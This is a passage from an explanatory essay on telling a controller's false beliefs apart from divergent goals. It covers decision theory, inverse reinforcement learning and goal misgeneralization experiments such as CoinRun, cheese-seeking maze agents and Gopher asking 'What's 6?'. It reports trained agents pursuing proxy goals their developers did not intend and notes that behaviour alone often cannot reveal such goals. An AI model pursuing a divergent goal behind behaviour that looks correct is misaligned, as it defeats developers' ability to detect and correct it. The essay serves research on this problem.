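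Smith's distinction helps with ordinary beliefs about gates and water, and it fits the correction test well. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the supposed belief is that a full reservoir would be good, and seeing an empty one doesn't contradict that.

David Lewis produced a more technical argument in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996). Let $H$ be the statement that the gate stays shut, and $H^\circ$ the statement that it would be good for the gate to stay shut. In its simplest form, the view Lewis attacked is that an agent wants $H$ exactly as strongly as it believes $H^\circ$:

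$$V(H) = C(H^\circ)$$

Here $V$ measures how desirable the agent finds something, and $C$ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly the agent believes it. In the decision theory that Lewis used, $V(H)$ is an average over the ways $H$ could come true, weighted by how likely each is if $H$ is true. Learning that $H$ is true leaves this average unchanged. If the equation always holds, learning $H$ must also leave the agent's belief in $H^\circ$ unchanged.

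That condition is easy to break. Suppose a gate will either stay shut or open, and in either case it would or wouldn't be good for it to stay shut. An agent gives each of these four possibilities a probability of 0.25. A reliable colleague then rules out the possibility that the gate opens and staying shut wouldn't have been good, so the other three now have a probability of 1/3 each. Staying shut would be good in two of them, so $C(H^\circ)$ is 2/3, and by the equation so is $V(H)$. If the agent next learns that the gate has stayed shut, two possibilities remain, and staying shut is good in one of them. $C(H^\circ)$ drops to 1/2, and $V(H)$ has to drop with it. But learning $H$ was supposed to leave $V(H)$ unchanged, so the equation can't hold for this agent throughout.

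Philosophers have disputed how much this proves. Huw Price (1989), in *Defending Desire-as-Belief*, proposed that a desire for $H$ should be as strong as the belief, assuming $H$ is true, that $H$ would be good. In the example, the strength of that belief is 1/2 before and after the agent learns that the gate has stayed shut, so the contradiction disappears. Lewis replied in his second paper that the amended view describes agents who all necessarily desire the good, but does not show that their desires are beliefs. Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, argued that Lewis's result also fails if what counts as good can depend on the agent's state of mind.

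An analyst can classify B without waiting for the outcome. If B has a standing desire for the good and is only mistaken about what is good, correcting the mistake will make it release water, so it isn't the agent in the example. If B keeps the gate shut even after accepting that a flood would be bad, its choices don't follow its beliefs about the good. Even if B's goal is defined as a belief, no measurement of rain, snow or water level could correct it, so an analyst would still need to list it separately from the forecast, with its own safety requirement.

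### Intelligence and goals

Someone could also object that, although beliefs and goals are different, accurate enough beliefs would produce good goals. On this view, B is possible only because it knows so little, and a system that really understood floods, houses and people would come to care about them.

Nick Bostrom (2012) argued against this in *The Superintelligent Will*. Under his orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end. A better forecaster with B's goal would simply be better at keeping the reservoir full.

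Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume's view of motivation. He argued that even if there are moral facts that would motivate any fully rational agent who understood them, an agent could be excellent at reaching its goals while lacking the ability to grasp those facts.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022), in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality*, argued that the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, or skill at reaching given goals, while warnings about superintelligent AI assume a general intelligence. A generally intelligent system might also be able to reflect on its goals and revise them. If so, the argument for catastrophic risk uses "intelligence" in two senses and is invalid.

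This may be a serious problem for the argument about superintelligence, but it doesn't affect the reservoir example. B needs only an accurate forecast and a rule that favors more water, and a programmer could easily write such a controller. The claim that a controller can combine a true process model with a divergent goal is much weaker than Bostrom's thesis, and it could be true even if every sufficiently wise being were good. It also doesn't imply that the combination is common. Systems that understand people better might more often learn the goals people intended, but only experiments can show how often.

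A more practical version of the objection is that information can correct B through retraining. If its developers retrained it on thousands of storms and penalised it for every flooded house, it might well start to release water. But retraining changes how the controller chooses, while the correction test changes only what it believes about the inflow, as a new sensor would. If the developers gave B the same storms as forecasting data, without the penalties, it would predict the next flood very accurately and still keep the gate shut.

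## Why behaviour alone may not separate a false belief from a different goal

An engineer who finds a real gate shut often has only the controller's choices as evidence of its beliefs and goals. Decision theorists have known since at least the 1960s that even someone who could see every choice the controller would make may be unable to work out its beliefs and goals from them.

This is called the problem of state-dependent utility. A state is one way the world might turn out, such as heavy inflow, and utility measures how much an agent values an outcome. Utility is state-dependent when the agent values the same outcome more in one state than in another.

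*Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed. She privately puts his chance of recovering within a year at 10%. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. Someone who assumed that money matters equally to her either way would conclude that she is 90% sure he will recover. But she may have little use for money if he stays paralysed. Her choice fits the 10% belief if a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he is well.

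### One set of choices, two explanations

The general result takes only a few lines. Suppose an agent gives state $s$ the probability $p(s)$, and action $a$ costs it $c_s(a)$ in that state. It picks the action with the lowest expected cost:

$$E(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,c_s(a)$$

Choose any positive factor $\lambda_s$ for each state. Multiply each probability by its factor, then divide by the total, $N = \sum_s \lambda_s p(s)$, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Adjust the costs in the opposite direction:

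$$q(s) = \frac{\lambda_s\,p(s)}{N}, \qquad d_s(a) = \frac{N\,c_s(a)}{\lambda_s}$$

When the new probabilities multiply the new costs, the factors cancel:

$$\sum_s q(s)\,d_s(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,c_s(a)$$

An agent with beliefs $q$ and costs $d$ makes the same choices as one with beliefs $p$ and costs $c$, because every action has the same expected cost for both.

At the reservoir, agent A has the assigned costs but believes the chance of heavy inflow is 0.05, when it is really 0.2. Agent D has the true belief, but its costs are A's multiplied by 0.25 under heavy inflow and by 1.1875 under light inflow.

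| | Agent A | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Believed chance of heavy inflow | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Cost of holding (heavy, light) | 100, 0 | 25, 0 |
| Cost of releasing (heavy, light) | 10, 10 | 2.5, 11.875 |
| Expected cost of holding | 5 | 5 |
| Expected cost of releasing | 10 | 10 |

Both agents hold, and they would also agree about opening the gate halfway or any other option an engineer might add. Yet A has a flawed process model, while D forecasts accurately but cares too little about what happens in heavy storms.

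Training could produce either agent. Suppose only one storm in twenty in the training data brought heavy inflow. A controller trained to keep its average penalty low would learn to hold, because heavy storms added little to the average. It might have learned that heavy storms are rare, or that they matter little. The penalties would be the same in both cases, so the training signal would not favour either.

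Economists usually avoid the problem by assuming that utility doesn't depend on the state of the world. Edi Karni's *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Leonard Savage's standard theory determines an agent's probabilities only under this assumption. According to Tsakas, Savage wrote to Robert Aumann that he was "willing to live with" this difficulty "until something better comes along".

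The assumption is less neutral than it sounds, because the probability inferred from someone's bets depends on the unit of value. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, describes an example from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane with two currencies whose exchange rate depends on whether an event happens. Suppose the currencies are worth the same if it happens, but the second is worth twice as much as the first if it doesn't. Someone who is indifferent between betting for and against the event in the first currency seems to give it a probability of 1/2. If the bets are in the second currency, the same person seems to give it a probability of 1/3.

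Some theorists reply that the difference doesn't matter, since both descriptions predict the same choices. Tsakas answers that people often want to know a belief for some other purpose. An employer deciding whether to renew the paralysed man's contract, for example, might want the wife's honest estimate. Similarly, a safety engineer wants to know what to repair, and better rainfall records would help A but not D.

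### A preference that no forecast explains

Re-weighting multiplies the losses within each state by a single positive factor, so it can change their size but not their order. Under heavy inflow, A and D both lose more by holding than by releasing, so both would open the gate if they were certain of a flood. The same is true of any other agent that re-weighting can produce from A.

Agent B, which values only stored water, keeps the gate shut even when it is certain that a flood is coming. If B had the assigned costs, no belief about inflow could explain this. An engineer who sees a controller do this therefore knows that a bad forecast isn't the only cause.

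Someone who still wanted to blame B's beliefs would have to suppose that B is wrong about something else, such as whether floods do harm. An agent with the assigned goal that believed floods were harmless would see no harm in holding, so it would hold in every storm. The engineer could test this by showing B what floods do to houses. If B still held, it might think the houses are empty, or that somebody has already moved them. Each hypothesis gives B a belief that information could correct, and the engineer can rule these hypotheses out one at a time. But there is always another to try, until the only one left is the philosophers' idea that B's goal is itself a belief.

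D also passes a test in which a flood is certain. Its fault appears only when the controller has to weigh one state against another, as a gate controller does before most storms.

### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Agents A and D are both perfectly rational, meaning each picks the best action given its own beliefs and goals. Without that assumption, many more explanations fit the same choices.

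Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the problem for inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer what an agent values from what it does. They describe an agent by a reward function, which scores actions in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy that gives the agent's action in every situation. The planner includes false beliefs, biases and forgetfulness. In these terms, A combines a faulty planner with the assigned reward, and D combines a sound planner with a different reward.

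Their basic theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The proof is a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. So even knowing the whole policy doesn't narrow down the reward. More experiments on a gate controller can't narrow it down either, because each one only fills in another part of the policy.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward, and they show that several absurd explanations are about as short as any. Suppose a gate controller always holds. One absurd explanation is that the planner holds whatever the reward, and the reward is zero for everything. Another is that the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward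 is 1 for doing what the policy does and 0 otherwise. A program that can already produce the policy needs only a few extra lines to produce either explanation.

They also show that simplicity hardly distinguishes an explanation from its opposite. If a controller seems to keep losses low on purpose, an almost equally short program describes one whose goal is to maximise losses but which always picks the worst action for that goal. Limiting the programs' running time doesn't remove the problem.

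These results show that the absurd explanations are among the simplest. To conclude that preferring simpler explanations leads to the wrong one, Armstrong and Mindermann also need to show that the sensible explanation is clearly more complicated. They conjecture that it is, and describe their arguments as mostly qualitative. For example, a sensible account of a person has to specify how strongly an irrelevant number affects what that person will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine.

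Critics object that the sensible explanation, even if it is complicated, may still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour if the behaviour really does come from a planner working on a reward. The absurd explanations, which contain the policy, would then be slightly longer. Critics also object that the argument proves too much. A physicist could "explain" the history of the universe with an empty starting point and a single law listing everything that ever happened, but few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics.

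The objection weakens the conjecture but gives an analyst little practical help, because a difference of a few lines in a program that nobody can write is weak evidence about a controller. It is also far from clear that a neural network contains a separate planner and reward, whereas physicists can usually distinguish laws from starting conditions.

Armstrong and Mindermann answer that people rely on shared assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, which they don't learn from observation alone. A later post, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, describes attributing preferences as a stance people take to find out what someone wants and satisfy it. An analyst could assume that a gate controller chooses sensibly given its beliefs and goal. This assumption excludes the mirror image and the planner that ignores its reward, but it doesn't separate A from D, because both choose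 sensibly.

### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

Researchers who try to recover both beliefs and rewards run into the same shortage of information. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes an agent's policy as

$$\pi = f(\beta, r, p)$$

where $\beta$ is how much the agent values later rewards compared with immediate ones, $r$ is its reward function and $p$ is its belief about what its actions will lead to. Observing the policy gives a researcher one quantity that depends on three unknowns, so something has to come from outside the data.

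For professional tennis players, the reward can be assumed. The paper describes a study of where they aim their serves, in which a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. By fixing this reward and restricting the form the beliefs could take, the researchers could work out what the servers believed about their chances with each kind of serve. The method works because hardly anyone doubts that professionals want to win the game. An analyst investigating a divergent goal can't make an equivalent assumption.

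Other researchers hold the agent's beliefs fixed and infer its reward. Amin and Singh, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), separate two kinds of ambiguity. The first, which they consider superficial, arises because some changes to the reward, such as doubling every value, don't affect the agent's behaviour. The second is more serious and arises because several rewards can fit the behaviour in one environment. An experimenter can reduce it by changing the environment, for instance by rearranging a maze. For a simple class of problems, *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) gives precise conditions under which observing two agents with the same reward but different environments or discount rates determines that reward up to a constant.

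These results assume that the agent behaves optimally and understands its environment. If an engineer moved a gate controller to a second valley with different weather, the controller's choices there would help to reveal its goal only if the engineer knew what it believed about the new weather. Wrong assumptions about an agent's behaviour can lead to faulty conclusions about its reward, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows how far an agent can depart from the standard models of behaviour before this happens.

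Bellot, Richens and Everitt (*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, 2025) ask how well an AI agent's past behaviour predicts what it will do somewhere new. They assume that a model of the world guides the agent, and derive bounds on its behaviour in environments nobody has observed. These bounds limit what can be predicted from behavioural data alone, so theorists who care only about predicting choices still face some of the problem. For example, A and D behave the same way as long as each keeps its own forecast. If the operators connected both to a reliable weather service, A would start to release water and D wouldn't.

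### What can separate A from D

The weather service works because it replaces the controller's belief with a known figure. If both agents accept a 0.2 chance of a heavy storm, A opens the gate, but D keeps it closed because it already believed 0.2. An engineer could also feed in every chance from 0 to 1. A would begin releasing water just above 0.1 and D only above about 0.35, which shows how much less weight D gives to heavy storms.

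This assumes that the controller adopts the figure and that receiving it doesn't change what the controller values. If A distrusted the service and kept its belief of 0.05, it would hold and behave exactly like D.

Ordinary evidence is much less useful than a stated chance. Suppose a gauge upstream reads high before 80% of heavy inflows and before 20% of light ones. After a high reading, A's belief rises from 0.05 to about 0.17 and D's rises from 0.2 to 0.5. Both now release, so an engineer might wrongly conclude that ignorance had been D's problem as well as A's. The reading changes the odds of heavy inflow by the same factor for both agents, so the re-weighting still holds. For the correction test, the analyst therefore has to know what the controller believes after it receives more information, as well as whether its behaviour improves.

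Choice frequencies can help separate beliefs from goals when single choices don't. *Bayesian Identification* (Lu, 2019) shows that an analyst can recover both an agent's beliefs and its state-dependent utilities from how often it makes each choice under two sources of information, provided one is strictly more informative than the other. According to UC Irvine's 2016 announcement of a talk on this work, *Bayesian Theory of State Dependent Utilities*, Lu assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and that signals don't affect its tastes. One application is to hiring, where an employer may reject applicants out of dislike or because of a belief about their ability.

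Changing the stakes would not distinguish A from D. If floods became twice as destructive, the expected cost of holding would rise to 10 for both, and they would be indifferent between holding and releasing. If floods were more destructive still, both would release. The test can expose B, assuming B knows about the damage, because B would go on holding however bad the damage became.

Jacques Drèze found that an agent's choices can reveal more when it can influence which state occurs. Suppose a diversion channel could lower the chance of heavy inflow by one percentage point, and each agent goes on holding. A would accept a loss of up to 1 to use the channel, because it counts a flood as a loss of 100. D would accept only about 0.25. But the engineer has to know what the agents believe about the channel. If both thought it would halve the chance of heavy inflow, A would accept a loss of up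 to 2.5 and D about 2.3, which would be hard to tell apart. Baccelli adds that the method fails if an agent's values in each state also vary with the action it takes. He also shows that some agents reveal their beliefs without being able to influence events, but agents that simply maximise expected utility do not.

An engineer could also ask the controller what it believes. Economists often pay people for accurate answers, and pay less the further the answer is from what happens. Tsakas shows that this fails when the person has a stake in the outcome. The paralysed man's wife would report a 90% chance of recovery, because she wants the payment if he recovers, which is when money is useful to her. If D valued its reward in the same lopsided way as its other costs, it would report 0.05, which is A's belief.

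Tsakas's solution is to ask about something in which the agent has no stake. Suppose a report predicts heavy inflow, and the controller knows there is an even chance that the report is random noise. The engineer asks how likely it is that the report was noise if inflow turns out heavy, and how likely if it turns out light. Say the answers are 1/4 and 2/3. The overall chance of noise is 1/2, so the controller must put the overall chance of heavy inflow at 0.4:

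$$0.4 \times \tfrac{1}{4} + 0.6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The chance of noise and heavy inflow together is $0.4 \times 1/4 = 0.1$, and the chance of noise, whatever the inflow, is 0.5. If the report is noise, the controller therefore puts the chance of heavy inflow at $0.1/0.5 = 0.2$. A noisy report carries no information about the inflow, so 0.2 must also be the controller's belief without the report. The method assumes that the controller reasons consistently about probabilities and doesn't care, once the inflow is settled, whether the report was genuine. An engineer could ask a language model directly what it believes instead of using rewards, but would then have to assume that the answer matches whatever drives the model's choices.

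Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls a bet from Bob. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob has been playing with great confidence. Alice may want to win money and judge from the cards that Bob is weak. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his manner that he is strong. Her goal and her belief about Bob's hand are both reversed in the second case, so she makes the same call. The remaining option for telling a false belief from a different goal is to examine the AI system's internals.

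If Alice were a short program, a reader could see whether it estimated her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it called when that chance was high or low. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that this works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest. A neural network's internal values have no names, so researchers looking for a belief or a goal there have to work out what each value represents.

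### Labels that rest on conduct alone

In STAMP, an analyst who sees the gate stay shut might write that the controller falsely believed heavy inflow was unlikely. If the shut gate is the only evidence for that belief, the label explains nothing, because it only restates the unsafe action as a belief that would have led to it. An analyst can always supply such a belief for both A and D.

The Mars Polar Lander doesn't have this problem because engineers could separately examine how its software recorded a touchdown and how it commanded the engines to shut off. This gave them evidence for the false belief besides the action it explained. For a trained controller, the equivalent evidence might be a logged forecast, or a test showing that the controller opens the gate once it accepts the true chance. Until analysts have such evidence, they should keep both the false belief and the divergent goal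 on their list of loss scenarios.

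## What experiments on goal misgeneralization found

By 2016, researchers were discussing whether a trained system might learn a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presented the first experimental examples, using agents that play simple video games. The researchers trained the agents by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more. The reward was correct in every game, so any wrong goal had to come from how the agents learned.

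### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts on the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earns points, and it is worth 10. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. The agents trained on 100,000 automatically generated levels, so they couldn't succeed by memorising a few routes.

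Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

An agent that ignores a coin will still bump into it sometimes, so the researchers worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than that, even when it had never moved in training. The coin therefore seems to have influenced them somewhat, though not enough to make them collect it reliably.

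The researchers then trained agents on levels with the coin sometimes placed at random. Moving it in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much less likely to run past it in testing, and moving it more often helped further. They separately counted agents that died or got stuck as failures of capability.

"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests two conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training has to be varied enough to teach skills that work in new environments, because an agent that has only memorised a sequence of moves will fail there. There must also be a proxy, an outcome that is correlated with the reward in training but not afterwards. In CoinRun, the proxy was reaching the right-hand end of the level. These conditions don't guarantee goal misgeneralization, but the researchers expect agents to learn a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended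 goal.

### What the value network had learned

The CoinRun agent has an actor, which chooses its moves, and a critic, or value network, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor.

Langosco and colleagues ran the critic on 950 images from different stages of the game, with and without a coin in view. The critic had learned to assign high value to the end of the level. Its estimate was much higher there than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

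The actor had learned a slightly different proxy from the critic's. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. If the actor had shared the critic's proxy, the agent would have stopped there or turned back.

This result suggests that an agent's value network, or critic, can be a misleading guide to its goal, even though it seems the obvious place to look. An analyst who relied on the critic here would have wrongly concluded that the agent's goal was to reach the wall.

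### Mazes, keys and chests

In the first maze experiment, the agent had to find a piece of cheese, which was always in the top right corner during training. When the researchers moved the cheese, the agent went to the corner anyway. They then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and made that region larger for each agent. Larger regions helped, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. Varying the cheese's position a little may not have helped much because heading for the corner still brought the agent close to the cheese.

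In the second maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line that appeared in random places, so it could not rely on position. In testing, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. Training gave the agent no reason to prefer colour to shape, or the reverse. Its choice of the gem was therefore goal misgeneralization if its developers wanted it to seek lines, but a success if they wanted it to seek yellow things.

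In the third task, the agent received a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to pick up every key. Testing had twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though half of them were useless. Its proxy, collecting keys, was a step towards the reward, unlike the wall in CoinRun, which was only next to it.

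The agent also occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. This looks more like a false belief, because the agent seems to have mistaken the inventory display for keys in the maze.

### Two definitions

An agent that scores badly in a new environment may have the wrong goal, or it may just be lost. Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal way to tell these apart. Let $\tau$ be the path an agent takes. The first step is to calculate how likely that path would be for an agent pursuing some goal $R$, averaged over all the goals it might have:

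$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R)$$

Here $\eta(R)$ is how plausible each goal was beforehand. The second step is to do the same for "devices", which follow fixed rules without pursuing a goal:

$$p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low but the behavior is, on average, more likely to have come from an agent with a goal than from a system without one. The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid. Their method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent with a goal had produced a path leading efficiently to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it hit a familiar route. However, they wrote these paths themselves rather than taking them from trained agents, and they acknowledge that the calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments.

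The term "goal misgeneralization" comes from *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022). They use it for competently pursuing a goal that worked only in training. They count a system as capable of a task if a little more training would enable it to do the task well, so a system can have a capability it isn't using.

Both definitions are based on behaviour. A system can meet them without explicitly representing its goal, and meeting them doesn't show what the system believes. The definitions distinguish wrong goals from incompetence, but they can't be used to tell apart the two reservoir controllers that made the same choices for different reasons.

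### Following the wrong partner

Shah and colleagues collected examples from several kinds of system, including an agent in a simulated three-dimensional world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for entering the correct next sphere and lost reward for entering a wrong one. It trained alongside an expert program that always visited the spheres in the right order, and it learned to do well by following the expert.

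The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that always used a wrong order. The agent followed this partner just as closely and kept receiving penalties. It could observe these penalties, so it had evidence that the order was wrong. An agent with the intended goal would have followed the partner into a wrong sphere or two, noticed the penalty and started to explore for itself.

For comparison, the researchers turned the agent's view of the world upside down. It then got stuck near the edge of the map, a capability failure, whereas with the bad partner it moved around the world as well as before.

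### "What's 6?"

Their other main example involves Gopher, a large language model from DeepMind. The researchers wanted it to work out simple sums such as $x + y - 3$ after asking the user for the value of any unknown letter. They put ten worked examples in its prompt rather than retraining it, and every example had exactly two unknowns.

Gopher handled one or three unknowns well, asking for each value and then working out the answer. When there were no unknowns, it still asked the user at least one question, such as "What's 6?", before answering.

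The examples in the prompt fitted two goals equally well. The goal could be to ask for whatever information was needed, or to always ask something before answering. Only a sum with no unknowns could distinguish the two, and the prompt didn't contain one. Gopher could do the sums, so it seems unlikely that it lacked information about the number 6.

### A network that detected coins

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) looked inside a CoinRun network in *Understanding RL Vision* before anyone reported agents running past the coin. They trained the network on the ordinary game, where the coin is always at the end, and it failed only about one level in 200. They then looked for features, which are patterns of activity in the network that respond to particular things on the screen, and measured how much each feature raised or lowered the critic's estimate.

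One feature responded strongly to coins and usually raised the estimated chance of success. Others responded to enemies, walls and buzzsaws, which the agent has to avoid. The network also made mistakes. In one case, a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall activated the coin feature, and the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single frame. Such an error is easy to describe as a flaw in the process model, although it was too brief to affect the agent's actions.

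To check their interpretation of the features, Hilton and colleagues edited the network to remove some of them. Removing the buzzsaw feature raised the share of levels lost to buzzsaws from 0.37% to 12.76%, without measurably changing the agent's other abilities. Making buzzsaws invisible to the original network raised the share to 32.2%, so the network must have had other ways of detecting them that the researchers hadn't found.

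The researchers point out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so a network can divide the credit between them in many ways. It might add 1% to its estimate for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. In the ordinary game, both give much the same result. The researchers didn't remove the coin feature or move the coin.

This network therefore represented the coin, at least in its usual place. Members of the team behind the later CoinRun experiments ran the same network on levels with the coin moved, and it too ignored the coin, although those levels came from a slightly different version of the game. Their search for a clear coin feature in those levels was inconclusive. The network may have detected the moved coin and ignored it, or it may have recognised coins properly only beside the end wall.

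### A network that tracked the cheese

The evidence from the maze is clearer. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco's networks, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five area at the top right. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner separated at some point, so the agent had to choose.

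The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. In the rest, it headed for the corner or reached neither. Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the routes separated, predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, so the choice wasn't random. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for walking distance. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

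About halfway through the network, they found that 11 of the 128 channels tracked the cheese. Each channel is a 16-by-16 grid of numbers, called activations, that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In these 11 channels, the numbers were high where the cheese was.

To test whether these channels affected the agent's behavior as well as tracking the cheese, the researchers replaced their activations with activations from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the second maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influenced the agent mainly, but not entirely, through the information they carried about the cheese's position.

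The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting a single activation in one channel, out of 32,768 activations, to a high value. This often sent the agent past the real cheese to the corresponding part of the maze. It was harder to send the agent to places far from the usual route to the top right, and the agent sometimes ignored the edit, just as it sometimes ignored cheese. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the actual cheese worked better still, so the network probably had other ways of tracking the cheese.

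In another test, researchers recorded the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting the difference from the activations while the agent was running made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. In a similar test for the corner, adding the difference made the agent more likely to go there, but subtracting it didn't make the agent less likely to.

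This network therefore represented the neglected feature. It encoded where the cheese was, but the agent often went elsewhere. It is less clear what the edits changed. Mini and colleagues describe them as a way of controlling the agent's motivation, but they also report that subtracting the cheese pattern often had the same effect as stopping the network from perceiving the cheese. Moving a high number across a map may change the network's representation of where the cheese is without changing the agent's tendency to seek it.

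### Remedies that vary the training data

The 2% result in CoinRun suggests that developers could fix the problem by breaking the link between the proxy and the reward during training, but the researchers in that experiment already knew which link to break. Shah and colleagues also recommend more varied training data, but warn that developers can't expect to anticipate every kind of variation that matters.

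Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tried to get round this by having the training process search for the useful levels. Their method depends on regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result on a level. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the average return that a policy $\pi$ gets on level $\theta$, its regret is

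$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Standard training optimizes a policy's average performance over a fixed mix of levels, while minimax regret training minimizes its worst regret on any level. To do the latter in practice, a second program keeps choosing levels on which the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on those.

As an invented example, suppose the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels and in 90% of levels after deployment. One agent always goes to the corner, so it loses nothing when the cheese is there and 0.5 when it isn't. Another goes to the cheese but is a little slow, so it loses 0.01 on every level.

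| | Average loss in training | Worst regret | Average loss after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Goes to the cheese, slowly | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Standard training would produce the first agent, since its average loss is half as large. Minimax regret training would produce the second instead, because the first agent would keep being trained on the levels where going to the corner fails.

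Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. In practice, training stops once a policy is within some tolerance of the best. If the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than that tolerance, standard training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy. But a policy whose worst-case regret is within the same tolerance of the minimum is also within that tolerance of the best possible result on any mix of the available levels.

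The proof requires that the training process be able to produce levels in which the proxy fails, so the method offers no protection if the simulator can't move the cheese. The reward must also be right in those levels, which may be unusual cases the developers didn't think about when they designed the reward.

In the experiments, standard training on randomly generated levels produced goal misgeneralization, and regret-based methods were more robust. In the cheese maze, those methods remained robust when only 1% of the levels distinguished the goals, but in a version of keys and chests they weren't more robust than standard training in every case. Current methods don't always find the policy that the theory describes. The more advanced ones misgeneralized less often, which is some reason to expect improvement.

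Another approach adds new data without new rewards. *CoinRun: Solving Goal Misgeneralisation* (2023) trained an agent on the usual levels, then let it continue learning, without reward information, on levels where the coin had been moved. The paper reports that this agent generalised correctly to the coin. Developers would still need access to levels like those the agent will meet after training, but they wouldn't have to score its behaviour on them.

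### Remedies that change what the agent observes

Developers can instead give the agent more information. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention two examples. Starace (2023) gave agents a description of the task in ordinary language, to make them more likely to learn the intended goal. The descriptions "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" differ even when both lead to the same square. Trinh and colleagues (2024) studied agents that detect when they are in an unfamiliar situation and can then ask an expert what to do, at a penalty. Asking could help even when every training level fits both goals, provided the agent recognises that something has changed.

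In the game experiments, showing the agent more of its surroundings would probably not have prevented the misgeneralization on its own, because a new input affects behaviour only if training rewards the agent for using it. The second maze agent could already see both colour and shape, and the maze network already tracked the cheese.

*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies agents that plan by proposing targets for themselves. It adds a component that estimates whether the agent can reach a proposed target and rejects those it can't. The paper argues that an agent with fewer false beliefs about what it can reach will also choose fewer bad targets, though the work wasn't designed around goal misgeneralization. The component may well help with impossible targets, but it wouldn't obviously help the CoinRun agent, whose target at the end of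 the level was reachable.

### Predicting the learned goal

Most of these experiments used small networks in games where the agent's intended goal was clear. Researchers also usually knew the proxy in advance because they had built it into the training levels. It is much harder to predict which of many possible goals an agent will learn.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict what it will do in unfamiliar environments. The study compares agents from over 100 training pipelines, each tested in more than 250 environments it had never seen. It focuses on agents trained in several stages with different goals. According to the paper, researchers still know comparatively little about how the sequence of stages affects what an agent finally pursues.

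## Whether goal misgeneralization is a mistake about which features matter

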